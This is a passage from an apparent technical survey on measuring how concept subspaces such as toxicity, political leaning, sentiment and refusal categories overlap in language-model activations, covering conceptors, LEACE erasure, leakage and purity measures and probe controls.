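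Two planes with both principal angles at 65° would also score 0.18, but every political direction would then overlap slightly with toxicity. In the earlier example, one political direction has no overlap with toxicity and the other overlaps strongly, so an editor could avoid the overlap by working with *e*₄ alone. This difference makes the angles worth reporting as well as the score.

When each concept has only one direction, the overlap is the squared cosine. For the climate-related values that Pan and colleagues studied, the overlap would be below 0.04 with one estimator and between 0.49 and 0.72 with the other. Squaring can make a link look weaker than it is in practice. An overlap of 0.09 means a cosine of 0.3, so by the rule in the first section, steering along one direction would shift the reading of the other by 30% of the push.

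When the subspaces differ in size, researchers usually divide by the smaller *k*. A single toxicity direction that lies inside a 20-dimensional political subspace then has an overlap of 1, even though removing it would leave 19 of the 20 political dimensions. Removing the political subspace would erase the toxicity direction completely. Using the same number of directions for both concepts avoids this ambiguity.

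### What counts as a high score

In a space with *d* dimensions, a random direction has on average *k*/*d* of its squared length inside any *k*-dimensional subspace, so the expected overlap between two random subspaces of rank *k* is also *k*/*d*. For two random planes in a model with 4,096 entries per activation, that is 2/4096, or about 0.0005. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) generated random planes for three models and got overlaps of 0.0005 or 0.0006, as the formula predicts.

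Overlap can easily exceed this level even when the model doesn't link the two concepts, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose a model has 4,096 dimensions, but nearly all the variation between texts lies in 100 of them. Any subspace estimated from texts will then lie mostly in those 100 dimensions. Two unrelated planes would overlap by about 2/100 = 0.02, which is 40 times the nominal chance level, and two unrelated 20-dimensional subspaces would overlap by about 0.20.

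A better baseline is the overlap between concepts that have no obvious connection. The researcher could estimate subspaces for concepts such as verb tense, mentions of colour and descriptions of the weather, using the same layer, estimator, rank and number of texts as for toxicity and politics. A few dozen pairs of these concepts would give a range of overlap scores. If the score for toxicity and politics falls inside that range, it is not evidence of a special link between them, even if it is far above *k*/*d*. The comparison should also include a pair that ought to be related, such as toxicity and negative sentiment.

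Shuffling the labels provides another check on some estimators. If the researcher assigns "toxic" and "civil" at random and takes the mean difference, the resulting direction reflects only chance differences between the groups, which are largest where activations vary most. The overlap between two such directions shows how much of the score arises because activations vary mostly in a few directions.

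The overlap also has a practical ceiling below 1, because two estimates of the same subspace from different texts will not match exactly. The split-half check described earlier gives this ceiling. For subspaces of equal rank, the overlap is the square of the similarity measure used there. Suppose toxicity and politics overlap by 0.12, unrelated concepts by 0.10 and the two halves by 0.60. The overlap between toxicity and politics is then 4% of the way from the baseline of 0.10 to the ceiling of 0.60. If unrelated concepts overlapped by 0.01 instead, the same 0.12 would be 19% of the way.

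### Removing a shared component first

The subspaces for two concepts can overlap because both concepts are related to a third. In a chat model, abusive text and politically sensitive text might both make a refusal more likely, so each subspace could include a refusal direction. To find out whether the subspaces overlap for any other reason, a researcher has to remove that direction from both before comparing them.

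Sharma and colleagues did this for five kinds of request that models tend to refuse: harmful, copyright-infringing, sexually explicit, deceptive, and otherwise against policy. They gave the model each request twice, once telling it to comply and once telling it to apply safety policies strictly, and subtracted one last-token activation from the other. They also used a third prompt, which just told the model to answer according to safety policies, to compute a *decision margin*, the log-probability of the word "REFUSE" minus that of "COMPLY".

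They then pooled the differences from all five categories and used PCA to find the main directions of variation. Every request has a score on each of these components. The researchers correlated the scores with the decision margins and selected the two components with the strongest correlations, positive or negative. If the columns of *V* are these two directions and the rows of Δ are the differences, the step that removes them is

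Δ′ = Δ(*I* − *VVᵀ*).

Finally, they applied PCA to each category's share of Δ′, kept two directions per category and measured the overlap between every pair of categories.

According to the paper, raw overlap is high because the categories share a decision mechanism, and removing that mechanism reveals the structure of each category. This explanation fits only Llama-3-8B well among the three smaller models. After the removal, the mean overlap, averaged over the last 12 layers, fell from 0.833 to 0.667 in Llama-3-8B, but it rose from 0.246 to 0.266 in Gemma-2-9B and from 0.301 to 0.332 in Mistral-7B.

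Removing a direction can increase the overlap between two concepts if that direction helped distinguish them. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their overlap is 0. If the second coordinate represents the decision to refuse, removing it turns both into (1, 0), and the overlap rises to 1. This could happen with toxicity and politics if both involved strong emotion, for example, but abuse made refusal more likely and political content made it less likely.

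The number of components removed mattered less here, since removing between one and four changed the mean overlap by less than 0.1 in every model. The earlier subtraction of the average difference may matter more. It removes whatever the strict instruction changes equally for all requests in a category, which is arguably the most obvious refusal signal, and leaves only how the change varies between requests.

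The raw and adjusted scores suit different purposes. The raw score is the relevant one for an engineer who plans to delete the toxicity subspace, because the edit will also delete any refusal direction in it. Reporting only the adjusted score could make that edit look safer than it is. The adjusted score better shows whether the model links toxicity and politics for reasons other than refusal.

Sharma and colleagues also re-estimated each category's subspace from resampled data, which gives a ceiling of the kind described above. At the eighth layer from the output, a category overlapped with its own re-estimates by 0.686 in Llama, 0.402 in Gemma and 0.331 in Mistral, while different categories overlapped with each other by 0.538, 0.306 and 0.306. They call the subspaces stable because the overlaps between re-estimates are hundreds of times the chance level. But in Mistral, two different categories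 were almost as similar as two estimates of the same one. The categories might be nearly identical in that model, or 100 requests per category might be too few to tell them apart.

The score seems to reflect differences in meaning. When the researchers applied the method to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user says, the overlap between the subspaces for mathematics and science ranged from 0.56 to 0.84, depending on the model. The overlap between those for science and matters of opinion ranged from 0.10 to 0.44.

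In a third dataset, two of the eight categories of refused request, "hate, harassment and discrimination" and "disinformation and deception", come somewhat closer to toxicity and politics. After the decision components were removed, these two overlapped by 0.00 in Gemma, 0.01 in Mistral and 0.44 in Llama. The Llama figure is only slightly higher than that model's average of 0.39 across all 28 pairs of categories, every one of which overlapped by at least 0.23. The comparison with toxicity and politics is loose, because disinformation is often not political and these subspaces are for refusing requests, not for reading abusive or political text.

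### Conceptors and the overlap of sentiment with political leaning

The closest published measurements replace toxicity with sentiment, and they use *conceptors*. A conceptor is a matrix that keeps some directions of an activation and shrinks others, according to how much a set of texts varies along each. If *R* is the covariance matrix of the texts' activations, the conceptor is

*C* = *R*(*R* + *λI*)⁻¹,

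where *λ* is a positive number that the researcher chooses. Along a direction where the texts have variance *r*, the conceptor multiplies the activation by *r*/(*r* + *λ*). With *λ* = 1, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90% of its length and one with variance 0.1 keeps 9%. To measure overlap, researchers ignore these strengths and compare the *k* directions with the largest variance.

In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (May 2026), Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues fitted conceptors to 100 pairs of sentences for each of three concepts: positive or negative sentiment, left or right political leaning, and depressed or healthy language. With ten directions per concept, sentiment and leaning overlapped by about 0.19 across three models, leaning and depression by about 0.20, and sentiment and depression by about 0.34. They also found an overlap of about 0.50 at layer 15 between views on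 abortion and views on LGBTQ rights.

That last score, between abortion and LGBTQ rights, is high. In the same study, the subspaces for the two sides of a single concept, such as positive and negative sentences, overlapped by roughly 0.50 to 0.67, so the two issues were about as close as two sides of one concept. An edit aimed at how a model handles one political issue could easily affect another, regardless of its effect on sentiment.

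In November, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared the three main concepts again in five models, using 20 directions per concept. The table shows the averages across layers and the chance level *k*/*d* for each model.

| Model | Chance level | Sentiment and leaning | Depression and leaning | Sentiment and depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.009 | 0.154 | 0.163 | 0.321 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.006 | 0.134 | 0.143 | 0.300 |
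| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.010 | 0.169 | 0.182 | 0.332 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.005 | 0.096 | 0.108 | 0.318 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.005 | 0.035 | 0.042 | 0.221 |

At all 168 layers across the five models, sentiment and depression overlapped more with each other than either did with leaning. This makes sense because both concern feelings. Leaning overlapped with sentiment at 7 to 24 times the chance level, but much of that could come from activations crowding into a few directions. Qwen has the highest overlap for every pair, and it is also the model in which a few directions dominate the variation. Without scores for unrelated concepts, it is hard to tell whether Qwen's overlap of 0.169 reflects a real link between sentiment and politics or is what any two concepts would score there.

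Another reason for caution is that a conceptor pools the sentences from both sides and, like the SVD method described earlier, ignores which side each one came from. Its main directions reflect whatever varies most among the sentences, including the policy under discussion and the wording as well as the leaning. To check for this, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues fitted 20 directions to left- and right-leaning sentences and measured how much of the left–right difference on a new policy topic they contained. They contained between 11% and 25% of it, depending on the model, while directions from neutral sentences about the same policies contained between 3% and 17%. The political subspaces therefore carry some information about leaning that neutral text lacks, but most of the left–right difference on a new topic lies outside them.

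Some of the extra overlap between sentiment and depression may also come from the sentences being similar in subject and style. The sentiment set has sentences like "I feel great today", and the depression set has ones like "Nothing interests me". Both are short statements about the speaker's state of mind, while the political sentences are about policies such as student debt.

Toxic text is mostly negative, so if sentiment is nearly separate from political leaning, as these results suggest, toxicity can overlap with leaning only slightly through sentiment. But toxicity also includes contempt, slurs and threats, which could have their own links to politics. The study also provides little evidence about political topic, because a centred conceptor is computed after subtracting the sentences' average, which removes what all the political sentences have in common.

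### What overlap implies for removing and combining concepts

Overlap has an exact meaning when a researcher removes a whole subspace. Let *u* be one of the directions of length one that span *B*. Removing *A* from it leaves a squared length of 1 − ‖*Aᵀu*‖². Averaging over all *k* directions gives

average squared length retained = 1 − overlap.

In the worked example, removing the toxicity subspace turns 0.6*e*₁ + 0.8*e*₃ into 0.8*e*₃, which has a squared length of 0.64, and leaves *e*₄ unchanged, with a squared length of 1. The average squared length is 0.82, which is 1 minus the overlap of 0.18. By the same rule, removing the leaning subspace in the five models would retain between 81.8% and 96.5% of the sentiment and depression subspaces. Removing sentiment from depression, or the reverse, would retain between 66.8% and 77.9%.

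These percentages weight all *k* directions equally, but the directions are rarely equally important. If 90% of the political variation among texts lay along 0.6*e*₁ + 0.8*e*₃ and 10% along *e*₄, removing toxicity would retain 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 1 = 68% of that variation, rather than 82%. A loss of length also doesn't imply an equal loss of information. Removing toxicity shortens 0.6*e*₁ + 0.8*e*₃ to 0.8*e*₃, but a new probe with larger weights could read the shorter direction just as well if there were little noise.

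Conceptors also let researchers combine concepts using operations modelled on logic. NOT *C* is *I* − *C*, which keeps what *C* would suppress. *C*₁ AND *C*₂ is (*C*₁⁻¹ + *C*₂⁻¹ − *I*)⁻¹, which keeps directions that both conceptors keep. *C*₁ OR *C*₂ keeps directions that either one keeps. If the conceptors are exact projections, the three operations give the perpendicular complement, the intersection and the combined span. In the worked example, the two planes have no direction in common, so AND would keep nothing, even though their overlap is 0.18.

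Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues argued from this that AND should work only for concepts with substantial overlap, while NOT should work for distant ones. They tested both on Gemma-2-2B with 300 multiple-choice questions for each pair of concepts. Each question had four answers, of which one expressed both concepts, two expressed only one concept each, and one was neutral. They recorded the probability the model gave to each answer.

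| Operation | Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics AND sentiment | Both | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Sentiment AND NOT politics | Sentiment only | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Abortion AND LGBTQ rights | Both | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights | Abortion only | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The results only partly support the argument. AND raised the probability of the "both" answer by 0.06 for politics and sentiment and by 0.05 for the two political issues, so the pair with far less overlap gained about as much as the other pair. But the model did not choose the "both" answer more often for politics and sentiment.

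The AND NOT results were more informative. When the researchers kept abortion and suppressed LGBTQ rights, the probability of the answer about LGBTQ rights alone fell from 0.31 to 0.22. When they kept sentiment and suppressed politics, the probability of the politics-only answer barely changed. Most of the sentiment-only answer's gain came from the neutral answer, which fell from 0.20 to 0.12. NOT seems to have had something to remove only where the subspaces overlapped. The exact sizes of these shifts deserve little weight, because the shifts are small, come from one model, and were shown for the best configuration of each method.

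### How rank, layer, centring and inner product change the score

The overlap score can rise or fall as the researcher adds directions. In the worked example, the score is 0.36 with only the first direction of each subspace and 0.18 with both. If the subspaces also shared a third direction, *e*₅, the score at rank three would be (0.36 + 1)/3 = 0.45. At very high ranks the score approaches 1 for any pair, since two subspaces that each fill the whole space are identical. Plotting the overlap against rank is therefore safer than choosing a single rank.

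The choice of layer can affect the overlap as much. In Sharma and colleagues' refusal experiment, the mean overlap in Llama was 0.31 at the twentieth layer from the output and 0.77 at the last layer. In Gemma it stayed between 0.23 and 0.35 at the layers reported. But in the November study, sentiment and depression had the highest overlap of the three concept pairs at every layer of every model, so comparisons between pairs may be more dependable than the individual scores.

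*Centring* means subtracting the average activation before looking for directions. Suppose political texts and cooking texts both have an average activation of (10, 0, 0), but the political texts vary along the second coordinate and the cooking texts along the third. Without centring, the two main directions are *e*₁ and *e*₂ for politics and *e*₁ and *e*₃ for cooking. The overlap is 0.5 because both pairs include *e*₁, which reflects only the shared average and is unrelated to either topic. Centring removes that average, which leaves *e*₂ for politics and *e*₃ for cooking, and the overlap is 0.

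At rank *k*, a shared average direction can add as much as 1/*k* to the score. The May study by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used ten directions and did not centre the activations, so up to 0.10 of its 0.19 for sentiment and leaning could come from a shared average direction. With centring, the same three models averaged 0.15 in November, but the rank had also changed from 10 to 20, so we can't attribute the whole drop to centring.

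The last choice is the inner product. If activations vary ten times as widely along the first coordinate as along the second, a researcher might divide the first coordinate by ten so that both vary equally. The overlap between (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) would drop from 0.36 to 0.006. The causal inner product discussed earlier is a rescaling of this general kind. Both conceptor studies use the ordinary dot product, which is the right choice for predicting what an ordinary projection will remove. But a researcher who wants to say that a model separates two concepts should check that the conclusion still holds after a reasonable rescaling.

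### The missing measurement

No one appears to have published an overlap score for toxicity and political content, whether "political" means topic or leaning. Studies of toxic subspaces mostly compare toxic directions with one another. Duan and colleagues, for example, found the same mix of similar and distinct toxic directions across layers in both GPT-2 and their Qwen model. A single "toxicity subspace" might therefore overlap with political content at one layer and not at another.

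In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) measure sharing differently, by counting the activation entries that personas have in common. They ran Llama 3 on statements that a particular kind of person would agree with, and searched for the entries in its last layer's activation that took unusual values. Four political personas (conservative, liberal, anti-immigration and anti-LGBTQ-rights) shared 386 of the 4,096 entries, or 9.4%, while five ethical outlooks, such as utilitarianism, shared 17.6%. The researchers conclude that the model represents political views more distinctly than ethical ones.

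These percentages can't replace the overlap score, because they count entries and don't compare directions. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) use the same two entries but are at right angles, so their overlap is 0. The directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) share only one entry and have an overlap of 0.36. The personas also differ in more than politics. Hostility towards immigrants or gay people can be both a political position and a form of abuse, so an anti-immigration persona might share entries with toxic text for either reason.

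Overlap could also be measured between refusals of political questions and refusals of harmful requests. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) defines political censorship as the subset of refusals due to the political sensitivity of the prompt. Some raw overlap is therefore likely, because both kinds of response involve refusing. The overlap left after removing the general refusal directions, as in the experiment on the five request categories, would be more interesting. No such score for political refusals seems to have been published, and it would concern when a model declines to answer, not how it represents abusive or political text.

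## Measuring what a subspace contains and what leaks out of it

An overlap score compares the directions of two subspaces, but it doesn't measure how much a probe could learn about politics from inside the toxicity subspace, or how much information about toxicity lies outside it. To measure both, a researcher can split each activation into the parts inside and outside the subspace, then train probes on each part. In May 2026, Naowarat and colleagues organised these tests into four measures.

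### Retention, leakage, purity and interference

To learn how an estimated toxicity subspace relates to political content, a researcher needs four probes. Two predict toxicity, one from the part of the representation inside the subspace and one from the part outside it. The other two predict political content from the same two parts.

| Measure | What the probe predicts | Where it looks | Best value | Worst value |
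|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Toxicity (accuracy) | Inside the toxicity subspace | Accuracy from the whole activation | Accuracy from guessing |
| Leakage | Toxicity (accuracy) | Outside it | Accuracy from guessing | Accuracy from the whole activation |
| Purity | Politics (error rate) | Inside it | Error rate from guessing | Error rate from the whole activation |
| Interference | Politics (error rate) | Outside it | Error rate from the whole activation | Error rate from guessing |

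"Guessing" here means always choosing the most common label. A good toxicity subspace has high retention and low leakage, which Naowarat and colleagues call containment. It also has high purity and low interference, which they call disentanglement.

The scores mean little without the best and worst possible values for comparison. A leakage of 60% is low if a probe on the whole activation gets 95% and guessing gets 55%, but it is as bad as possible if the probe on the whole activation also gets 60%. The measures aren't very informative when accuracy on the whole activation is poor, because there is little detectable information about the concept to leak.

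### LEACE and its guarantee

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure), a method that removes everything a linear probe could use to detect a concept. They proved that no linear probe can do better than a constant prediction, on the losses that probes normally minimise, exactly when the average activation is the same for every label. This is because a linear probe's average score for the toxic texts equals its score for the average toxic activation, so if the toxic and civil averages are identical, the probe's average scores are too.

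Many edits would make the averages equal, and LEACE uses the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance. For a concept with two labels, the edit is

LEACE(*h*) = *h* − *d* × [*dᵀ*Σ⁻¹(*h* − *μ*)] / [*dᵀ*Σ⁻¹*d*],

where *d* is the mean difference between the labels, *μ* is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The edit subtracts a multiple of *d*, but the direction Σ⁻¹*d* determines how large that multiple is. Ordinary removal uses *d* for both purposes.

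The four texts from the section on estimation show why this matters. The toxicity direction is (1, 0), the tilted political direction is (0.6, 0.8), and each kind of text appears equally often.

| Text | Activation | After removing (1, 0) | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, non-political | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Insult, non-political | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Calm, political | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | (1.1, 0.8) |
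| Insult, political | (1.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | (1.1, 0.8) |

Both edits erase toxicity, but ordinary removal also shrinks the gap between political and non-political texts from length 1 to 0.8, while LEACE leaves it unchanged at (0.6, 0.8). As in the earlier steering example, one concept can be changed alone even when the two directions overlap (here by 0.36). *MidSteer* (2026) shows that removing a single steering direction is a special case of LEACE in which activations have a mean of zero and vary equally in every direction.

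The guarantee covers only the texts used to fit the edit. LEACE equalises the averages in that sample, but the averages for new texts will differ slightly, and a probe can detect the difference. He, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when the concept's signal is strong, the squared size of this difference grows in proportion to *d*/*n*, where *d* is now the number of entries in an activation and *n* is the number of texts used to fit the edit. A model whose activations have twice as many entries therefore needs about twice as many texts for the same protection.

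They tested this with four image models and 85 pairs of facial attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. After LEACE, linear probes had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data for every pair, as the theorem requires. On new images, the average AUC ranged from 0.538 to 0.554 across the four models. This leak is small, but testing only on the fitting data would miss a leak of any size.

### Leakage within each group of texts

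LEACE makes the average activations of toxic and civil texts equal over the whole collection, but they can still differ among the political texts alone. Suppose insults move an activation by *a* + *c* in political texts and by *a* − *c* in non-political ones. In a balanced collection, the mean difference is *a*, so LEACE removes *a* and leaves *c*. A probe trained on all the texts then fails, but one trained only on the political texts can still detect toxicity from *c*. Researchers should therefore measure leakage separately for political and non-political texts, as well as overall.

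He and colleagues prove that when two concepts' labels are correlated, no edit can hide one concept from linear probes both overall and within each group defined by the other, while keeping that other concept linearly readable. For example, if toxic texts are more often political, the political signal also helps predict toxicity. An edit that hides toxicity overall must either remove the political signal or offset it with an opposing toxicity signal within the political and nonpolitical groups.

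Their medical example shows both problems. In a collection of chest X-rays, 88% of the images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. Using LEACE to erase information about the tube also reduced a linear probe's AUC for detecting a collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the better of a linear probe and a small neural network could still detect the tube with an AUC of 0.771. A modified version of LEACE that equalised the averages within each diagnosis left the tube about as detectable (0.767) but kept the AUC for the diagnosis at 0.865.

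Fitting LEACE to an unbalanced mix of toxic and political texts could likewise make a political probe less accurate, even if the model represented the two concepts separately.

### Gender and profession in BERT

Naowarat and colleagues applied the four measures to short biographies, each labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions. BERT turned each biography into a single vector. The researchers split the biographies into three parts, as described earlier, and estimated a gender subspace and a profession subspace with five methods, including LEACE and the weights of a linear probe. All figures are percentages.

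| Subspace | Estimator | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Probe weights | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender | LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Gender | Best value | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Profession | Probe weights | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession | LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Profession | Random directions | 53.4 | 74.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
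| Profession | Best value | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

(Some retention scores exceed the "best" value because probes with fewer inputs can generalise better.)

Both gender subspaces have near-perfect retention, so retention alone doesn't distinguish them. But after the subspace derived from the probe weights was removed, a new probe still identified gender with 98.7% accuracy. After LEACE, accuracy was 58.6%, not far above the 53.5% from guessing. BERT evidently carries information about gender in more than one place, and two different subspaces can each contain nearly all that a linear probe needs. It is therefore misleading to call either one "the" gender subspace, or to draw conclusions about how BERT represents gender from the angles of just one.

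The last two columns show the asymmetry mentioned in the first section. Both gender subspaces had close to the best possible purity and interference. But a probe could predict gender from the LEACE profession subspace with 73.4% accuracy, and removing that subspace lowered gender accuracy from 99.1% to 84.9%. Naowarat and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to size. One direction can't distinguish 28 professions, while a subspace built to distinguish them has more than enough dimensions to encode gender too.

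The paper describes the profession subspaces as having less than ideal purity, but a comparison with random subspaces suggests a more favorable interpretation. A probe could identify gender 95.4% of the time from a random subspace of the same size, so the LEACE profession subspace contains less information about gender than an arbitrary one would. Some of the remaining information is also unavoidable, because the share of women varies by profession in this dataset. Knowing that a biography describes a nurse, for example, is enough to guess the gender fairly well. Other estimators did much worse. Gender accuracy was 99.2% with a subspace built from the average activation for each profession.

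LEACE's leakage was higher in versions of BERT fine-tuned to predict professions. After the edit, a probe identified gender with 68.5% accuracy in these versions, compared with 58.6% in the original model. Guessing gives 53.5%.

### Speech sounds and speakers in HuBERT

The experiment on the speech model HuBERT included a harder test of generalisation. Naowarat and colleagues estimated subspaces for 39 speech sounds and for 40 speakers, then trained and tested the probes on the same sounds from 40 other speakers.

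The LEACE subspace for sounds worked fairly well. Its retention was 82.6%, compared with 87.8% from the whole activation, and its leakage was 29.6%, where guessing would give 7.8%. The speaker subspace was much worse. A probe identified new speakers more accurately from outside it (54.4%) than from inside it (48.9%). Removing this subspace had almost no effect on the recognition of sounds, so interference can be low even when a subspace captures its own concept badly.

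The purity of the speaker subspace again depended on the estimator. With the class-average method used in earlier studies, a probe could recognise 61.3% of sounds from that subspace. This is weak evidence of mixing, because a random 40-dimensional subspace gave 57.7%. With LEACE, the figure was only 11.7%.

Containment was poor because the researchers estimated the subspace from too few speakers. When they used the same recordings to fit LEACE and train the probes, leakage fell to the level of guessing. They then estimated the subspace from 1,172 speakers and allowed it to have more dimensions. HuBERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so the largest subspace in the table covers most of the activation space.

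| Dimensions | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
| 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
| 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |

As the speaker subspace grows, it captures more information about speakers and leaks less, but it also captures more about sounds. At 500 dimensions, a probe can recognise 69.8% of sounds from inside the subspace and 82.9% from outside it, so much of the information about sounds must be available in both places. Removing the subspace seriously impairs sound recognition only at 700 dimensions.

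Political topics may be more like speakers than speech sounds, because new politicians and disputes keep appearing, while a language's set of sounds is fixed. A subspace estimated from some issues can miss much of the others, as the tweets about five political targets showed. Adding directions could reduce this leakage, but the subspace would then include more information about toxicity. It would therefore help to plot all four measures against the number of directions, as in the table, rather than choose one number in advance.

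### Using one concept's axis to read another

Testing many concepts at once can show whether a low purity score is unusual. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) mainly studied valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. They wrote nine short stories about different emotions, had a language model paraphrase each one 50 times, and averaged the activations for each story. Their valence axis was the first principal component of the nine averages. Without any sentiment labels, it separated positive from negative film reviews with an AUC of 0.832 in Qwen3-4B.

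This axis retains a lot of sentiment, but leakage is nearly total. A probe on the whole activation reached an AUC of 0.909, and a new probe trained after removing the axis still reached 0.907. This drop was larger than the drop from removing random directions, so the axis does contain sentiment, but the model also represents sentiment in other directions.

Radwan and colleagues built axes for 20 other concepts in the same way, including fear, sarcasm and urgency, and used each axis to classify the test stories for all 20. The average AUC was 0.97 when an axis matched the concept and 0.83 when it didn't. They take the gap as evidence that the method finds a separate direction for each concept rather than a single axis for emotion. That seems right, but 0.83 is far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so most axes also carried a good deal of information about other concepts.

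Some of the 0.83 comes from the scoring, because the researchers flipped each axis to whichever orientation gave the higher AUC. No score could therefore fall below 0.5, and an axis unrelated to a concept would average somewhat above 0.5. The stories might also share differences in style or tone. As with overlap scores, a baseline from unrelated concepts would help show how much of the remainder reflects shared meaning.

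The table of scores was also asymmetric. The sarcasm axis classified other concepts best, with an average AUC of 0.89, but the other concepts' axes averaged only 0.67 when classifying sarcasm. Every axis was a single direction, so a difference in the number of dimensions can't explain this asymmetry, as it might for gender and profession.

In another test, the researchers removed the politeness component from their happiness axis. The axis's AUC for detecting politeness fell from 0.793 to 0.560, while its AUC for detecting happiness rose from 0.912 to 0.988. Since removing politeness also improved happiness detection, the original mixing must have come at least partly from how they estimated the axis.

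Toxicity was the one clear failure. An axis built from toxic stories separated toxic from civil online comments with an AUC of only 0.59. Radwan and colleagues offer two compatible explanations. Toxicity may need several directions, as the studies of toxic subspaces suggest, or the stories, which came from a Qwen model trained to avoid abuse, may have been too mild to represent real toxic comments.

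The comparison with the other concepts was also uneven, because their tests used stories written in the same way as those used to build the axes, while the toxicity test used real comments. This difference can't fully explain the toxicity result, since the valence axis did transfer to real reviews. If a single direction built from real toxic comments worked well, the mild stories would be the more likely cause of the low score. For now, an AUC of 0.59 is weak evidence that models lack a compact representation of toxicity, and a researcher shouldn't use this axis to measure toxicity's overlap with politics.

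### Controls for the probes

All four measures depend on probes, and a probe can succeed for reasons largely unrelated to the concept. The simplest control is to compare the probe's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label, as in the tables above. Using equal numbers of texts with each label lowers this baseline to 50%, and AUC doesn't depend on how common each label is.

A harder baseline is a model with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scan study of a dead salmon, in which standard statistics found activity related to human emotions. The paper reports a similar false discovery with an untrained BERT, where a simple probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. An untrained network has learned nothing about sentiment, but different words still produce different activations, and a probe can learn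 which of these tend to come from positive reviews.

Researchers who followed Olmo 3 7B, an open language model, through its training computed the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. At the earliest checkpoints, including one near initialisation, this direction already separated held-out prompts with an AUC of about 0.9. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so a few characteristic words were probably enough to distinguish them. When the researchers reworded the test prompts, the AUC at early checkpoints fell to about 0.6–0.8. The AUC on the reworded prompts rose over training, which is better evidence that the model had learned something about harm.

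Toxicity probes are especially prone to this problem because swear words are such strong clues. Researchers should therefore run the same probe on an untrained copy of the model and report both scores. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) did this with a method for finding features in individual activation entries. The method scored 0.801 on the trained Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.608 on an untrained one. For Mistral 7B, the scores were 0.844 and 0.679. The paper attributes the untrained models' excess over 0.5 to similarities between the input vectors for words, which survive random processing.

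Training a probe on shuffled labels tests whether it is flexible enough to learn any labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on real and arbitrary labels, and defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. A probe that scores 90% on real labels and 85% on arbitrary ones may have mostly memorised its data. In their part-of-speech tests, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks but more selective.

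Shuffling labels can also preserve a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that could have done well just by detecting each activation's position in a chain of reasoning. The control shuffled labels only among activations from the same position. The probes still beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B, so they must have detected more than position. For toxicity, the equivalent would be to shuffle the toxicity labels separately within the political and non-political texts. A control probe could then succeed only by using politics. Any such shuffle needs to be repeated many times. In the Olmo study, 20 runs with random labels averaged an AUC of 0.51, but individual runs at later checkpoints were often far above or below that.

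Testing on new topics and new wording checks whether the probe has learned the intended concept. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examined probes that detected malicious prompts with 99–100% accuracy. It then replaced the harmful content with harmless content while keeping the prompts' structure, and accuracy in one set of tests fell to between 18% and 37%. The probes had relied on phrasing and trigger words, so they classified most of the harmless prompts as malicious. Civil sentences with the same structure as the insults, like those in the section on building texts, guard against this.

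Finally, a linear probe can miss information that a more flexible one would find. Suppose civil texts all have a coordinate of 0, while half the toxic texts are at +1 and half at −1. The averages are equal, so a linear probe fails, but a probe that squares the coordinate can identify every toxic text. In the facial-attribute experiment by He and colleagues, small neural-network probes had AUCs of 0.863 to 0.903 after LEACE, while the linear probes were barely above 0.5. Language models are also non-linear, so later layers might be able to use such information.

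However, a flexible probe may itself compute some of what a researcher wants to attribute to the model, so it makes sense to report leakage with both a linear and a non-linear probe, each with its shuffled-label control. If leakage were high only with the non-linear probe, the concept would be absent from the averages of the remaining activations but still present in the activations themselves.

### A worked example for toxicity and politics

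All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has a collection of texts in which half are toxic, and half of both the toxic and non-toxic texts are political, so guessing gives 50% accuracy for either label. Linear probes on the whole activation get 92% accuracy for toxicity and 96% for politics. The estimated toxicity subspace has two dimensions and the political subspace has ten. On held-out topics, the four measures are as follows.

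| Measure | Toxicity subspace | Political subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | 90% accuracy for toxicity | 95% accuracy for politics |
| Leakage | 62% accuracy for toxicity | 58% accuracy for politics |
| Purity | 46% error for politics | 29% error for toxicity |
| Interference | 5% error for politics | 14% error for toxicity |

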